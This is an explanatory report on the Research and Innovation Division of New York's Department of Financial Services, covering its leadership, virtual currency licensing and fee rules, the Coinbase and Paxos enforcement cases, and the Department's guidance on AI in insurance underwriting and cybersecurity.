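# The Research and Innovation Division of New York's Department of Financial Services, and the Department's Move into AI Oversight

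## What the division is, who created it and who has led it

The Research and Innovation Division is the part of the New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS) that licenses and supervises companies dealing in virtual currency, the state's legal term for bitcoin and similar digital units. It was created in July 2019 and also handles innovation policy, economic research and data questions for the rest of DFS.

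The division's importance for AI policy is indirect. Kaitlin Asrow, who ran it for more than three years, has been Acting Superintendent of the Department since October 2025. The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), New York's law on companies that train the most powerful AI models, takes effect on 1 January 2027. A separate DFS office will administer the law, but the division is the closest thing the Department has to a precedent, because it is where DFS learned to oversee a young technology industry and to hire people who understood it.

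### The Department and its powers

New York's Legislature created DFS in 2011, after the 2008 financial crisis, by merging the state's Banking Department, founded in 1851, with its Insurance Department, founded in 1859. DFS now supervises more than 3,100 institutions with nearly $10 trillion in assets, according to agency figures in *New York financial regulator marks 15 years, cites consumer recoveries* (2026). In 2024, Adrienne Harris, then the superintendent, listed more than 1,900 insurance companies and more than 1,300 banks and other financial firms, including credit unions, foreign banks, credit reporting agencies and student loan servicers (*Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2025 Executive Budget*). DFS had 1,390 staff and a budget of about $361 million in 2025, according to Insurance Journal.

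The superintendent heads DFS. Big I New York's *NY DFS Superintendent Adrienne Harris Resigns* explains that the governor appoints the superintendent and the State Senate votes on whether to confirm the choice. The superintendent can write regulations within the limits of state law, issue guidance on how firms should follow them, and penalise firms that do not.

In licensing, DFS decides whether an applicant may do business. Supervision lasts for as long as the company keeps its licence. DFS reads its reports, questions its managers and watches for problems. An examination is a closer inspection of a firm's records and controls by DFS staff. At a bank, the examiners also rate capital, management, liquidity (the bank's ability to pay out cash on demand) and other areas from 1 (sound) to 5 (critical). If a firm breaks the rules, DFS can take enforcement action. It may fine the firm, order it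 to stop a practice, or negotiate a consent order, in which the firm agrees to binding terms.

Examiners can find a weakness without anyone acting on it. DFS closed Signature Bank in March 2023, and Harris later said that all the banks that failed that weekend had shown "persistent threes, at least" in critical areas such as liquidity risk management. Harris thought the Department needed a fixed process for examiners to report repeated poor marks to executive management, who would then have to decide on an extra examination, a memorandum of understanding or a consent order. "If those issues aren't bubbling up, we can't take proper action," Banking Dive quoted Harris as saying. New York had practised this kind of supervision since the nineteenth century, and a similar failure could occur in newer subjects.

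### Virtual currency, the BitLicense and the trust charter

New York's rules define virtual currency as digital units used as a means of exchange or a store of value. The term covers bitcoin as well as stablecoins, whose issuers aim to keep them at a steady price, usually one US dollar. Since 2015, any company that does virtual currency business involving the state or its residents has needed permission from DFS. Most apply for a licence under Part 200 of Title 23 of the state's regulations, known in the industry as the BitLicense. Some instead use a limited purpose trust charter under the state Banking Law, which lets a company hold assets for other people.

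New York was the first state to create a licence for virtual currency, the BitLicense. Introducing an interview with Asrow in *NEW IN NEW YORK*, Barefoot (2022) writes that the licence lets DFS look at a whole firm, while federal agencies divide the firm by activity and argue over which tokens are securities and which are commodities. Chambers' *Financial Crime 2026* (2026) warns firms that getting a BitLicense starts a supervisory relationship in which the Department continues to scrutinise them.

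In the January 2024 testimony, Harris told legislators that no other prudential regulator in the United States, state or federal, had powers designed for virtual currency. (Prudential regulators oversee the financial soundness of firms.) That claim now needs qualifying because Congress passed the GENIUS Act, a law on stablecoins, in July 2025.

### Lacewell's creation

Linda Lacewell, then superintendent, announced the division on 23 July 2019 and named Matthew Homer as its first head, with the title Executive Deputy Superintendent. Lacewell said the division and its appointments would make DFS "the regulator of the future", according to a statement reproduced in the law firm Orrick's *NYDFS creates fintech Research and Innovation Division* (2019). It was the third new division that year, after Lacewell combined consumer protection and enforcement in April and set up a cybersecurity division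 in May. The law firm Pillsbury read the July announcement as the result of Lacewell's plan to hire a dedicated expert on financial technology, or fintech, which she had described to the *New York Law Journal*.

Homer's division absorbed the existing DFS virtual currency team, which had by then issued just over 20 BitLicenses. The Next Web's *New York financial regulator sets up new division to police cryptocurrency businesses* (2019) predicted that the move would change little in licensing at first. Lacewell also gave the division new responsibilities for financial exclusion (people whom ordinary banking does not reach), consumers' rights over their own data, and innovation in the market. Jones Day's *NY DFS Doubles Down on Fintech, Consumer Protection, and Cryptocurrency Regulation* left open whether the division would address the compliance burden of the BitLicense, which some fintech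 firms regarded as an obstacle to innovation. Lacewell founded the division and Harris later enlarged it, though some accounts credit Harris with creating it.

Before joining the department, Homer worked at the fintech companies Plaid and Quovo and advised the World Bank and the US Agency for International Development, among others, according to Financial Health Network's *Matthew Homer*. Homer later returned to industry, joining the venture capital firm Nyca Partners and then raising $5.1 million for a crypto investment fund, Fortune (2024) reported.

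The departure came in the summer of 2021, within weeks of Lacewell's on 24 August. Lacewell cited the coming change of governor after Andrew Cuomo's resignation. DFS was meanwhile advertising for a deputy superintendent in the division to specialise in virtual currency, according to cryptonewz's *NYDFS Hiring New Deputy Superintendent for Virtual Currency* (2021). Asrow did not take over the division until February 2022. No interim head appears in press reports from those months, and DFS may have left the job open.

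### Growth under Harris

Governor Kathy Hochul nominated Harris in August 2021. Harris led DFS in an acting capacity until the Senate confirmed the nomination on 25 January 2022, with nine of its 63 members voting against, according to *Former Obama Advisor and Finance Executive Confirmed as New York's Top Financial Regulator* (Mellins, 2022). According to cryptonewz (2022), Harris spoke at the previous day's nomination hearing of strengthening the BitLicense team to clear a backlog of applications.

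The virtual currency team already had a new chief by then. Peter Marton had joined from the consultancy Promontory Financial Group as deputy superintendent in December 2021 (The Block, *NYDFS installs a deputy superintendent for crypto*, 2022). Marton left for the private sector in September 2023 (Blockworks, *NY's top crypto regulator is leaving office this month*). Kenneth Coghill, who had supervised technology risk at the Dubai Financial Services Authority, succeeded Marton in 2024 and took charge of licensing, examining and monitoring BitLicense holders (CoinDesk, *Ken Coghill*). Homer and Marton, the two most senior people on virtual currency before Asrow's promotion, each left for the private sector after about two years. In the 2022 interview, Asrow and Marton had discussed the difficulty of attracting talent. Barefoot said it helped that DFS, unlike many other agencies, let its staff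 own crypto assets within limits.

The few published staff numbers are hard to reconcile. Harris said in January 2024 that the virtual currency unit had grown "from a handful of employees to more than 60" since 2021. Fortune (2025) reported that Asrow's staff "grew by 60" over four years, which seems to refer to the whole division. In February 2026, Asrow (2026) said in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget* that the virtual currency team's headcount had tripled. If the team tripled to just over 60, it began with about 20 people, which is more than a handful. Harris may have been counting from an earlier point, before the first new hires arrived. The early 2024 figure of just over 60 is the firmest of these. The starting size remains uncertain, but the growth was large by any of these counts.

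The growth was part of a wider rebuilding of DFS. Harris described the DFS of 2021 as underfunded, with low morale, high turnover and decades-old technology. As a superintendent's account of a predecessor's agency, this may not be impartial, but DFS did hire 336 people between January 2022 and January 2024. The Legislature also gave DFS authority to charge virtual currency companies for the cost of overseeing them.

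DFS has often called its virtual currency team one of the largest of any regulator. In 2024 Harris called it "the largest virtual currency regulatory team in the nation", and by the time of Asrow's appointment the Department was comparing it with teams worldwide. The claim rests on the Department's own headcount, and neither Harris nor the later announcement gave numbers for any other regulator. Insurance Journal wrote of "what DFS says is" one of the largest teams, and Orrick's *Kaitlin Asrow appointed as Acting Superintendent of NYDFS after Adrienne A. Harris resignation* (2025) used the word "purportedly". Sixty specialists is a lot for a state agency, and the claim may well be true.

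The division's duties grew along with its staff. By June 2022 Asrow's responsibilities included economic research, innovation policy and virtual currency. Data governance, meaning the rules for how an organisation keeps, checks and uses its data, also became one of them. Harris had created the first data governance office at DFS. The Department's later advertisement for the head of the division, published on Mediabistro as *Executive Deputy Superintendent for Research & Innovation*, lists reviewing applications from virtual currency firms and supervising those firms first, followed by financial inclusion and policy on new areas of innovation. It also describes the division as a "central resource" for the rest of DFS on data analytics, data governance and quick policy development. The division had been mainly a licensing team with a broad mandate in 2019, but had become, at least on paper,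 an internal adviser to the whole Department.

### Kaitlin Asrow

Asrow started out in the Middle East, working on economic development projects that brought products such as crop insurance to new markets. Asrow then did consulting and research at the Center for Financial Services Innovation, now the Financial Health Network, before joining the Federal Reserve System as a senior policy advisor, working for the Board of Governors in Washington as well as the San Francisco reserve bank. The job, which covered fintech, data governance, privacy and artificial intelligence, was to lead supervision and innovation policy across the 12 district banks and to coordinate with the other federal bank regulators. Asrow has also published on data protection and open banking, and holds a bachelor's degree from Stanford and a master's in public policy from the University of Chicago, according to *Kaitlin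 Asrow*, a profile from NAIC, the national association of insurance regulators.

This is the background of a policy specialist who had dealt with AI as a risk inside banks. It does not include building or testing AI systems, which the division's main work did not require.

Sources disagree about when Asrow joined DFS. Some give 2021, probably by counting back from the "four years" of service mentioned in the autumn 2025 announcements. Asrow gave the year as 2022 in testimony, the NAIC profile has the same year, and Banking Dive gives the month as February. This is the date to accept, and it makes Asrow's tenure at the division about three years and eight months, which rounds to four years.

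In that time, by Asrow's account, the Department issued 11 pieces of guidance on virtual currency and collected more than $200 million through enforcement. Harris testified that DFS imposed its first penalties on virtual currency companies, including Coinbase and Robinhood Crypto, in these years, and that in 2023 it ordered Paxos to stop issuing BUSD, a stablecoin that carried the brand of the exchange Binance.

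Hochul announced on 29 September 2025 that Harris was leaving and that Asrow would become Acting Superintendent on 18 October. Asrow still held the acting title on 9 October 2026, so the Senate had not confirmed a permanent appointment, and there is no public report that Hochul has nominated anyone. Harris waited about five months between nomination and confirmation. Asrow has used the powers of the office as Acting Superintendent, proposing a full set of rules for stablecoin issuers on 9 June 2026 to bring New York into line with the GENIUS Act (King & Spalding, *New York Charts Its Course*, 2026). Chambers' *Blockchain & Crypto-Assets 2026* (2026) calls the handover "continuity, not pivot".

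The division has a new permanent head. According to Hill (2026), in *NY Regulator's Fintech Unit Chief Is Ex-BigLaw, CFPB Analyst*, DFS announced on 24 March 2026 that it had promoted to Asrow's old job a staff member who had previously worked at a large law firm and at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal consumer regulator. DFS had advertised the post at a salary of $172,787 to $213,995. It required at least ten years in the financial services industry and three years of managing people, but no experience in software or AI.

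## How the division licenses, supervises and charges virtual currency companies

### From application to licence

A start-up that wants to open an exchange where New Yorkers can buy and sell bitcoin needs permission from DFS. So do companies that transmit virtual currency, hold it for customers, convert it to or from ordinary money, or issue it. Companies that only write and publish software do not need permission, as the law firm Carter Ledyard notes.

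The start-up can apply for a BitLicense or a limited purpose trust charter. A limited purpose trust company lacks a bank's general power to take deposits or make loans, according to Orrick's *NYDFS grants limited purpose trust charter to fintech subsidiary* (2026). With a BitLicense, the start-up would also need a money transmitter licence if it handled dollars. The BitLicense application fee is a non-refundable $5,000, according to Cabral, Weed and Castañeda's *NYDFS' Virtual Currency Oversight Plan Lacks Clarity* (2023).

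NYDFS's *Part 200. Virtual Currencies* sets no fixed minimum for capital. The superintendent decides how much each company needs, based on its assets and debts, its expected volume of business and how easily it could raise cash. Under the custody rule in NYDFS's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations*, if customers have left 1,000 bitcoin with a company, it must hold 1,000 bitcoin and cannot lend or pledge them. The company must also keep a surety bond or a trust account in US dollars to protect its customers.

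The exchange also needs an anti-money-laundering programme, with internal controls, independent testing, a compliance officer and staff training. NYDFS's *In the Matter of Coinbase, Inc* (2023), a settlement with one of the largest exchanges, describes how such a programme should work. The company verifies its customers' identities, checks their names against federal sanctions lists and gives each a risk rating. Monitoring software raises an alert when, for example, a customer who usually trades small sums trades large ones. Staff review the alert, and the company must report suspicious activity to the federal government within 30 days of detecting it. Under separate cybersecurity rules, the company must tell DFS about a serious incident within 72 hours.

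Few start-ups can meet all these requirements at once, and in June 2020 DFS proposed a conditional licence for them. Goodwin's *New York Department of Financial Services Announces New Virtual Currency Initiatives* (2020) explains that a newcomer could open for business with the support of a company that already held a BitLicense or charter. The established company might supply capital, systems or staff while the newcomer worked towards a full licence. PayPal, already an established company rather than a start-up, received the first conditional licence that October, with the trust company Paxos as its partner.

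Once licensed, a company must file quarterly financial statements and audited annual accounts, and must get DFS's consent before it materially changes its business or its ownership. DFS must examine the company at least once every two calendar years.

### Slow approvals

DFS has 90 days to decide on an application once it is complete. But the superintendent judges when an application is complete and can extend the period, so the deadline puts little pressure on the Department.

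For years the number of licences stayed close to the 20 or so that the division inherited in 2019. Blockworks reported 25 holders for 2020, and in December 2022 there were 22, including three licensed that year. These counts may not be strictly comparable, since some lists mix licences with trust charters. Blockworks also cited a law firm's estimate that obtaining a licence could cost $100,000 or more, at least 20 times the application fee.

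DFS has accepted part of the criticism. Harris (2025), in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2026 Executive Budget*, told legislators that the Department had inherited "years-long backlogs in applications and filings". A year earlier, Harris had explained that the remedy was a "60-Day List" of every filing more than 60 days old. DFS cleared more than 11,000 filings in 2023, but those came from the banking and insurance divisions, and Harris gave no comparable figure for virtual currency.

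In the 2025 testimony, Harris also defended the strictness of the process, crediting the virtual currency team with keeping FTX, Voyager and Celsius out of New York. All three collapsed in 2022, which is a serious argument for strict regulation. It does less to justify delays, because a regulator can refuse a bad applicant quickly. A New York charter did not guarantee safety either. The team successes Harris listed included the return of $2.1 billion in digital assets to customers of Gemini Trust Company, which DFS had chartered.

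### Adding rules through guidance

The division has kept Part 200 current mostly by issuing guidance, which tells companies what DFS expects under the existing rules and is quicker to write than a regulation. When DFS penalised Paxos in 2025, it charged the company with violating regulations, but also noted that the company had fallen short despite guidance from 2022.

New coins were an early problem because there were thousands of them, and an exchange that had to wait for DFS to approve each one would fall behind competitors elsewhere. Under the June 2020 framework, a company could write its own coin-listing policy and certify that a new coin met it, without asking DFS about that coin. DFS also published a Greenlist of coins that any licensed company could use without prior approval.

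DFS tightened this framework in 2023, after a year of bankruptcies and falling prices. It cut the Greenlist back sharply, according to Jenner & Block's *Fintech Focus*. According to the consultancy Deloitte (2023), companies now had to assess each coin's risks more strictly, add protections for retail customers and plan how they would remove a coin from sale. The Chamber of Digital Commerce, an industry group, objected that DFS was shifting the burden of compliance onto companies and could order a coin's removal unilaterally, without due process. The objection has some force, since companies had built their businesses around the freedom the 2020 framework gave them.

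In April 2022, DFS issued guidance on blockchain analytics. A blockchain is a public record of transactions, but it shows wallet addresses instead of names. Specialist software can link these addresses to known criminals or sanctioned groups. DFS told companies to use such tools when they check customers, monitor transactions and screen for sanctions, and to adjust the settings to their own business risks.

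In June 2022, a month after the stablecoin TerraUSD collapsed, DFS addressed the risk that a stablecoin issuer might not have enough money to repay all its coin holders. Issuers under its supervision must hold reserves worth at least as much as the coins in circulation, keep those reserves apart from their own funds, and invest them in safe assets such as short-term US Treasury bills. They must redeem coins at full value, normally within two business days, and have an independent accountant check the reserves every month.

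DFS issued its custody guidance in January 2023, after the failure of FTX. FTX's new chief executive had told Congress that the exchange mixed customers' assets with its own, and the National Law Review contrasted this with New York's approach. A custodian in New York must give each customer a separate wallet or use pooled wallets that contain only customers' assets, with a ledger showing who owns what. It also needs DFS's approval before it passes assets to another custodian. The guidance aimed to protect customers if the custodian became insolvent, according to Schulte Roth & Zabel's *NYDFS Releases Guidance for BitLicensees and Limited Purpose Trust Companies* (2023). DFS updated the guidance in September 2025.

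### Who pays for supervision

For the BitLicense's first seven years, DFS charged companies an application fee but did not charge them for supervision. Banks and insurers paid for their own oversight, but the law under which DFS had created the BitLicense did not provide for such charges. The Legislature authorized them in 2022, and the resulting regulation, 23 NYCRR Part 102, took effect on 19 April 2023. Harris said the money would let DFS keep building its team, according to Markets Media's *NY DFS Aims to Collect Costs from Virtual Currency Firms* (2022).

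Only BitLicense holders pay under Part 102. Trust companies pay under an older rule, and a company with both a licence and a charter receives a bill for each (NYDFS, *N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 23 § 102.1*). DFS can charge BitLicense holders for the cost of overseeing their virtual currency business, plus a share of its general overheads that the superintendent considers "just and reasonable".

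The annual bill has two parts:

- **Supervisory component** = hourly rate × (the company's share of staff hours for transactions + its share of staff hours for custody)
- **Regulatory component** = (total operating cost − the supervisory components of all holders) ÷ number of holders

The hourly rate is the average pay and benefits of the staff involved, plus a multiplier for overheads. To divide the hours, DFS ranks each company as small, medium or large by its number of New York transactions, and again by the value of the virtual currency it holds for customers everywhere. In each ranking, the small tier accounts for 5% of all supervisory hours, the medium tier for 15% and the large tier for 30%. Transactions and custody therefore each account for half the hours, the same split given in Perkins Coie's *NYDFS Implements Virtual Currency Assessments Rule*.

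It is not entirely clear how each tier's hours are divided among companies. Cabral and colleagues divide them by the total number of BitLicense holders, but that would leave most of the hours unassigned. More likely, the companies in a tier share its hours equally, and the example below is based on that assumption.

All the figures in this example are invented. There are 20 BitLicense holders, and overseeing them costs $12 million a year. Staff spend 40,000 hours on supervision at $150 an hour, which comes to $6 million. The remaining $6 million is split equally, so each company pays a regulatory component of $300,000. By transactions, ten companies are small, six are medium and four are large. By custody, 12 are small, five are medium and three are large. The start-up has grown into a busy exchange that keeps few coins for its customers. It is one of the four large companies by transactions,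 so it pays for a quarter of the 12,000 hours spent on that group, or $450,000. It is also one of the 12 small companies by custody, so it pays for a twelfth of the 2,000 hours spent on that group, or $25,000.

| Invented company | Transactions | Custody | Regulatory component | Annual bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy exchange, little custody | $450,000 | $25,000 | $300,000 | $775,000 |
| Custodian, few transactions | $30,000 | $600,000 | $300,000 | $930,000 |
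| Small in both | $30,000 | $25,000 | $300,000 | $355,000 |

DFS sends four quarterly bills based on its estimated budget and a fifth that corrects for actual costs. It can also charge a single company for a particular examination or investigation. Under NYDFS's *N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 23 § 102.6* (2023), the superintendent may consider how serious the suspected violations are and whether the company tried to hide them when deciding whether to charge it individually.

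Cabral and colleagues object that companies cannot easily predict these bills. The superintendent decides the overhead multiplier, the share of general overheads and the use of special charges, none of which the regulation defines precisely. A company's bill also depends on how many others are in its tier. If one of the exchange's three large rivals shrank into the medium tier, the exchange would pay for a third of the 12,000 hours instead of a quarter, and its bill would rise by $150,000 even though its own business had not changed. Cabral and colleagues also doubt that size is a good measure of how complex a company is to supervise, but they accept that the system gives DFS a steadier income than licence fees and may make a regulator less dependent on fines.

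DFS adopted the rule as proposed and does not seem to have directly answered the point about predictability, but it promised to review the tiers every year, according to Arnold & Porter's *What New York Virtual Currency Licensees Should Know* (2023). It refused to add an appeals process, saying companies could talk to the Department or challenge a bill in court under Article 78, the state's procedure for contesting agency decisions.

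### Coinbase: a backlog that grew under supervision

DFS licensed Coinbase in January 2017. Examiners began a review in May 2020 and that September sent the company a report describing weaknesses in customer checks, transaction monitoring and sanctions screening. For many individual customers, Coinbase's file contained little more than a copy of a photo ID. DFS made the company hire an independent consultant, and in 2021 it opened an enforcement investigation.

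By then Coinbase was growing much faster than its controls. It had 15 times as many new sign-ups in May 2021 as in January 2020. In the spring of 2021, someone opened an account in a corporation's name without its authority and moved more than $150 million through it in a day. Coinbase found out six days later, from the corporation's bank. By the end of the year, more than 100,000 alerts were waiting for review. Fortune (2023) placed this backlog in 2020, but DFS dated it to late 2021, which means it built up after the examiners had reported and while investigators were already at work.

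In February 2022 DFS required Coinbase to accept an independent monitor, whom DFS would select. The company had hired more than 1,000 contractors to clear the alerts, and in April it told DFS that the backlog was gone. But when an audit firm sampled the roughly 73,000 alerts that three contractors had cleared, more than half of the sample failed. For one contractor and one type of alert, the failure rate was 96%. Coinbase's own reviewers had noticed serious problems in March, but DFS did not hear of them until July.

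In the settlement of 4 January 2023, Coinbase agreed to pay a $50 million penalty and spend another $50 million on compliance within two years. Coinbase called the settlement "a critical step". The examiners had identified the right weaknesses before the worst of the growth, but more than two years passed between their report and the penalty, and DFS's account of the case mentions no limit on new customers in that time.

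### Paxos and the BUSD stablecoin

The Paxos case tested whether DFS could supervise a company's dealings with a partner that DFS did not regulate. In 2019 Paxos, which had held a New York trust charter since 2015, began issuing the Binance-branded BUSD. Binance was not supposed to serve Americans on its main platform. When DFS asked about Binance's controls, Paxos drafted a reassuring letter for Binance to sign and tested none of its claims, according to DFS's *In the Matter of Paxos Trust Company, LLC*. In July 2020 DFS had Paxos sign an agreement to keep checking Binance's controls.

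Three months later, the press reported that Americans were getting onto the platform by disguising their location. After DFS asked Paxos about this, Paxos found 99 of its own US clients sending BUSD directly to Binance's main platform, and two Paxos employees managed to trade there from New York. DFS finished an examination in 2022 and concluded that Paxos could not effectively monitor illicit activity at Binance. On 13 February 2023, DFS announced that it had ordered Paxos to stop issuing BUSD. CeFPro reported that existing coins kept their one-dollar value while Paxos wound the product down.

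This forceful step did not set off a panic, but it came more than two years after the press report. DFS had asked sensible questions early on, but the answers came from companies with a commercial interest in the partnership, and Binance's written assurances revealed less about its controls than two employees' attempts to log in.

The consent order of 7 August 2025 revealed a second failure, unrelated to Binance. A network of customers had probably laundered money for about five years through Paxos, which DFS had chartered and was supervising. Paxos had received subpoenas or information requests about 32 of the accounts, but its staff never connected them. It had also accepted 11 businesses from the same single-storey strip mall in South Florida without noticing the link. DFS did not say who discovered the network, or whether its own examiners had missed it in earlier reviews.

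Press accounts were imprecise about some of the figures. American Banker's *Paxos fined $48.5M over AML and Binance oversight failures* combined a $26.5 million penalty with $22 million that Paxos agreed to spend on its own compliance between 2025 and 2027, of which it had already spent $3.1 million. Coinspeaker's *NYDFS Fines Paxos $48.5M Over AML Violations Related to Binance Partnership* linked Paxos's failures to $1.6 billion in illicit transactions. That sum covers transactions in several currencies across the whole Binance platform from July 2017, two years before BUSD existed. Paxos said it had fixed the problems more than two years before the settlement and that they had not affected customer accounts.

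### After the GENIUS Act

Until 2025, New York wrote its own stablecoin rules with no federal standard to match. The GENIUS Act sets national requirements for companies that issue dollar stablecoins and takes effect no later than 18 January 2027. An issuer with up to $10 billion of coins in circulation may choose state supervision if federal officials accept the state's rules as substantially similar to the federal ones. An issuer that exceeds the limit must either come under federal supervision as well, stop issuing new coins or obtain a waiver.

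The division therefore has to fit its stablecoin work to a standard it does not control, which the rules Asrow proposed in June 2026 are meant to do. DFS also competes for the largest issuers with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal regulator of national banks. On 31 July 2026, a global stablecoin issuer that had held a BitLicense since 2015 announced that DFS had granted a trust charter to one of its subsidiaries. Earlier that month, an affiliate of the issuer had received final approval from the OCC for a national trust bank charter. At least one large company therefore still thinks New York's approval is worth having alongside the federal one. The Act is about stablecoins, so the start-up with the bitcoin exchange would still have to apply to DFS for a BitLicense or a charter.

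## The division's research work and the Department's rules on AI in finance

Besides licensing virtual currency companies, the division works on economic research, innovation policy, financial inclusion and data governance for the whole Department. Asrow named these four fields in the February 2026 budget testimony but mentioned no study from them, so this work is harder to judge than licences and penalties. On inclusion, Asrow reported that DFS had approved nine new Banking Development Districts and branches, which bring banks and credit unions to underserved areas, but credited the Department as a whole rather than the division.

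The division's role is clearer in AI policy. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in the Underwriting and Pricing of Insurance*, Asrow (2025) told two Assembly committees about setting up one internal committee on the policy implications of AI and another to oversee the Department's own use of it. At the end of 2025, Asrow, by then Acting Superintendent, introduced the first DFS policy on staff use of AI. Staff can try AI tools in supervision, research and investigations once a proposed use has passed a review. Asrow argues that regulators learn a technology's risks and limits partly by using it.

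### The 2021 techsprint

The best-documented attempt to change how DFS gathers data came earlier, under Lacewell, when DFS announced a techsprint in October 2020. A techsprint is a short event at which regulators, companies and programmers build trial software together. DFS's partners were the Conference of State Bank Supervisors and the Alliance for Innovative Regulation, a nonprofit that promotes better technology in regulation. Public descriptions of the event name DFS as the sponsor and do not mention the division, though the companies involved were the ones the division supervises.

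Financial firms sent DFS reports quarterly or, in some cases, annually, often in old formats that staff had to process by hand. The Alliance for Innovative Regulation's *NY Department of Financial Services (DFS) TechSprint Series* explains that some of the data was poor and that the data could be too old to act on by the time anyone reviewed it. The pandemic had delayed reports further, according to The Block's *NYDFS invites digital asset firms to 'techsprint' aimed at digitizing financial reporting* (2020). The proposed remedy was machine-readable reporting, in which a company's systems supply data in an agreed format that the regulator's software can read directly. DFS started with virtual currency companies because their systems were already highly digital.

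The event ran from 1 to 12 March 2021. As CoinDesk's *State of Crypto* (2021) reported, DFS set four problems:

- getting financial data from companies more often, with early warning of trouble
- collecting transaction data in real time and screening it for illicit finance
- using AI to find risks in supervisory reports that arrive in many formats
- helping companies warn one another about scams and ransomware

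Nine teams took part. One winning team built a dashboard that showed several risk measures on a single screen. Another proposed pooling companies' data in an industry-run self-regulatory organisation, which would pass relevant results to DFS. A third won the prize for the most functional prototype with a tool that analysed data from BitLicense holders to help examiners decide where to look. These details come from *Sprinting Toward Surveillance* (Schifano, 2021), a sponsored article by a member of the third team whose employer sells surveillance software. Schifano called the event "a big success", but also listed obstacles that two weeks of programming could not remove. Trading venues had no common reporting method, the regulations were unsettled, and putting so much data in one place raised questions about privacy and security.

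The organisers had hoped to turn the results into common standards and open-source software that DFS and other regulators could adopt. There is no public evidence that DFS adopted them. FINOS, a foundation for open-source financial software, has a project page on its site titled *NY-DFS Cryptocurrency Digital Regulatory Reporting*, but the page is an unfilled outline with headings such as "The Solution" and a placeholder for the contact address. Virtual currency companies still file quarterly financial statements.

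DFS instead modernised its systems by building an online portal, DFS Connect. Insurance Journal reported at the launch that DFS planned to use it for all licensing, examinations, financial statements and legal filings by 2027. Virtual currency examinations moved onto the portal in February 2026. Asrow said the portal gives DFS real-time data, and it should at least bring together records scattered across old systems. But uploading quarterly statements to a portal does not replace them, which was the aim of the techsprint.

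### Insurance underwriting and pricing

The Department's most detailed AI guidance is Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, which DFS issued on 11 July 2024. It covers underwriting (deciding whether to insure someone and on what terms) and pricing. Asrow said in December 2025 that the division had "worked closely with colleagues in the Insurance Division" to release it. Two months later, Asrow told legislators, "I developed three pieces of guidance" on AI, including this letter. The earlier statement better describes who did the work, since it also credits the insurance staff.

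DFS wrote the letter to explain existing law. New York already prohibited various forms of discrimination in insurance, and those prohibitions apply whether a clerk or a model makes the decision. The letter also covers consumer data that insurers get from outside sources, because a model can discriminate without data on anyone's race if another variable stands in for it. Credit history is a familiar example from before the current wave of AI. Bell (2025), in *Testimony of Chuck Bell*, cited a 2015 investigation by the advocacy group Consumer Reports, which found that New York drivers with clean records but poor credit paid an average of $3,162 for car insurance, while drivers with excellent credit and a drunk-driving conviction paid $2,573. Bell, a programme director at the group, argued that credit history can act as a proxy for race and income.

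DFS therefore expects an insurer to check whether the data going into a model correlates with membership of a protected class, such as a racial group. It must then assess what comes out, in at least three steps:

1. Test whether the results fall disproportionately hard on a protected class.
2. If they do, decide whether the difference has a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation.
3. Search for a less discriminatory method that still meets the business need, and document the search.

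Suppose, using invented figures, that a life insurer relies on shopping records to decide whom to accept. Out of every 1,000 applicants from each of two racial groups, it accepts 900 from the first and 720 from the second, so the second group's acceptance rate is 80% of the first's. The insurer might explain the gap by showing that shopping records help predict early death, but it would still have to look for alternatives. If a model without those records accepted 890 and 830 and predicted deaths almost as well, the original would be hard to defend.

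DFS listed several statistical techniques that insurers could use for such comparisons. It expects insurers to repeat the assessment regularly and after any material change to the model, and to test outputs at least once a year. An insurer can make the comparison only if it knows or can estimate which group each customer belongs to. In 2025, DFS adopted rules that require commercial insurers to collect demographic data that policyholders volunteer. Asrow presented the rules as a way to combat discrimination and health inequities and did not connect them to AI testing, but the data could make the tests more reliable.

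An insurer's board and senior managers must oversee its use of AI, and the insurer must keep an inventory of its AI systems. It remains responsible for understanding any model it buys from a vendor. DFS advises insurers to seek the right to audit vendors, "where appropriate and available", and to require vendors to cooperate with regulators' inquiries. Insurers should tell customers that they use AI or outside data, and should give anyone they turn down the reasons and the source of the information behind those reasons.

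Staff from several parts of DFS began drafting a framework for checking this as soon as the letter came out. The checks are part of market conduct examinations, which cover how fairly an insurer treats its policyholders. In December 2025, Asrow said the process was still at an early stage. If examiners find that an insurer's AI discriminates, DFS may open an enforcement investigation.

### Objections to the insurance letter

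DFS does not usually invite comments on a circular letter, but it published a draft of this one for comment in January 2024. Respondents included insurers, trade associations, advisory firms and universities, according to Workforce Bulletin. Alston & Bird's *NYDFS Issues Final Circular Letter Guidance on Use of AI in Insurance* (2024) noted that the final text stayed close to the draft, with several changes.

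Lawyers who advise insurers think the final circular does more than explain existing law. Hinshaw told clients in *NYSDFS Issues Final Circular for Insurers on Artificial Intelligence and External Data* (2024) that the circular "imposes significant obligations" and signals what DFS will enforce. It also departs from the model AI bulletin published by NAIC, the insurance regulators' association, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Locke Lord QuickStudy*. An insurer that works in many states may therefore have to run a separate compliance process for New York.

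Asrow answers that the duties are the same for manual processes and AI, just as the same traffic laws apply to manual and automatic cars. This is right about the ban on discrimination but less convincing about the three-step assessment, since a general ban does not require an insurer to document a search for alternatives. Guidance also has force once examiners start checking compliance with it, as it did in the Paxos case.

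Consumer Reports welcomed the letter but had the opposite complaint, that DFS had left too much out. The letter does not apply to AI used in marketing, settling claims or detecting fraud, although a lawsuit had already alleged that State Farm's fraud-detection software disadvantaged Black customers. Bell also wanted insurers to keep looking for fairer alternatives while they develop a model, and wanted customers to have a right to human review of automated decisions.

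DFS partly addressed the timing by asking for regular assessments. Asrow's only comment on scope was that DFS might develop its approach further as examinations showed how insurers were using AI. Asrow also told the committees that financial firms still rarely used AI without a parallel manual process. That may have been accurate in December 2025, but the practice does not give customers a right to human review, so they would have none to request if their insurer dropped the manual process.

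### From AI-assisted fraud to frontier models

On 16 October 2024, DFS sent a letter on AI and cybersecurity to the firms it regulates. Harris wrote that AI had let criminals commit crimes "at greater scale and speed", but had also made firms better at detecting and preventing attacks. One risk was social engineering, in which an attacker tricks an employee into giving up access or money. AI makes this easier because a criminal can use it to imitate a manager's voice or face. Goodwin (2024) summarised the recommended defences: login checks that can withstand AI-generated fakes, staff training on deepfakes, closer monitoring, and an inventory of every system that uses AI.

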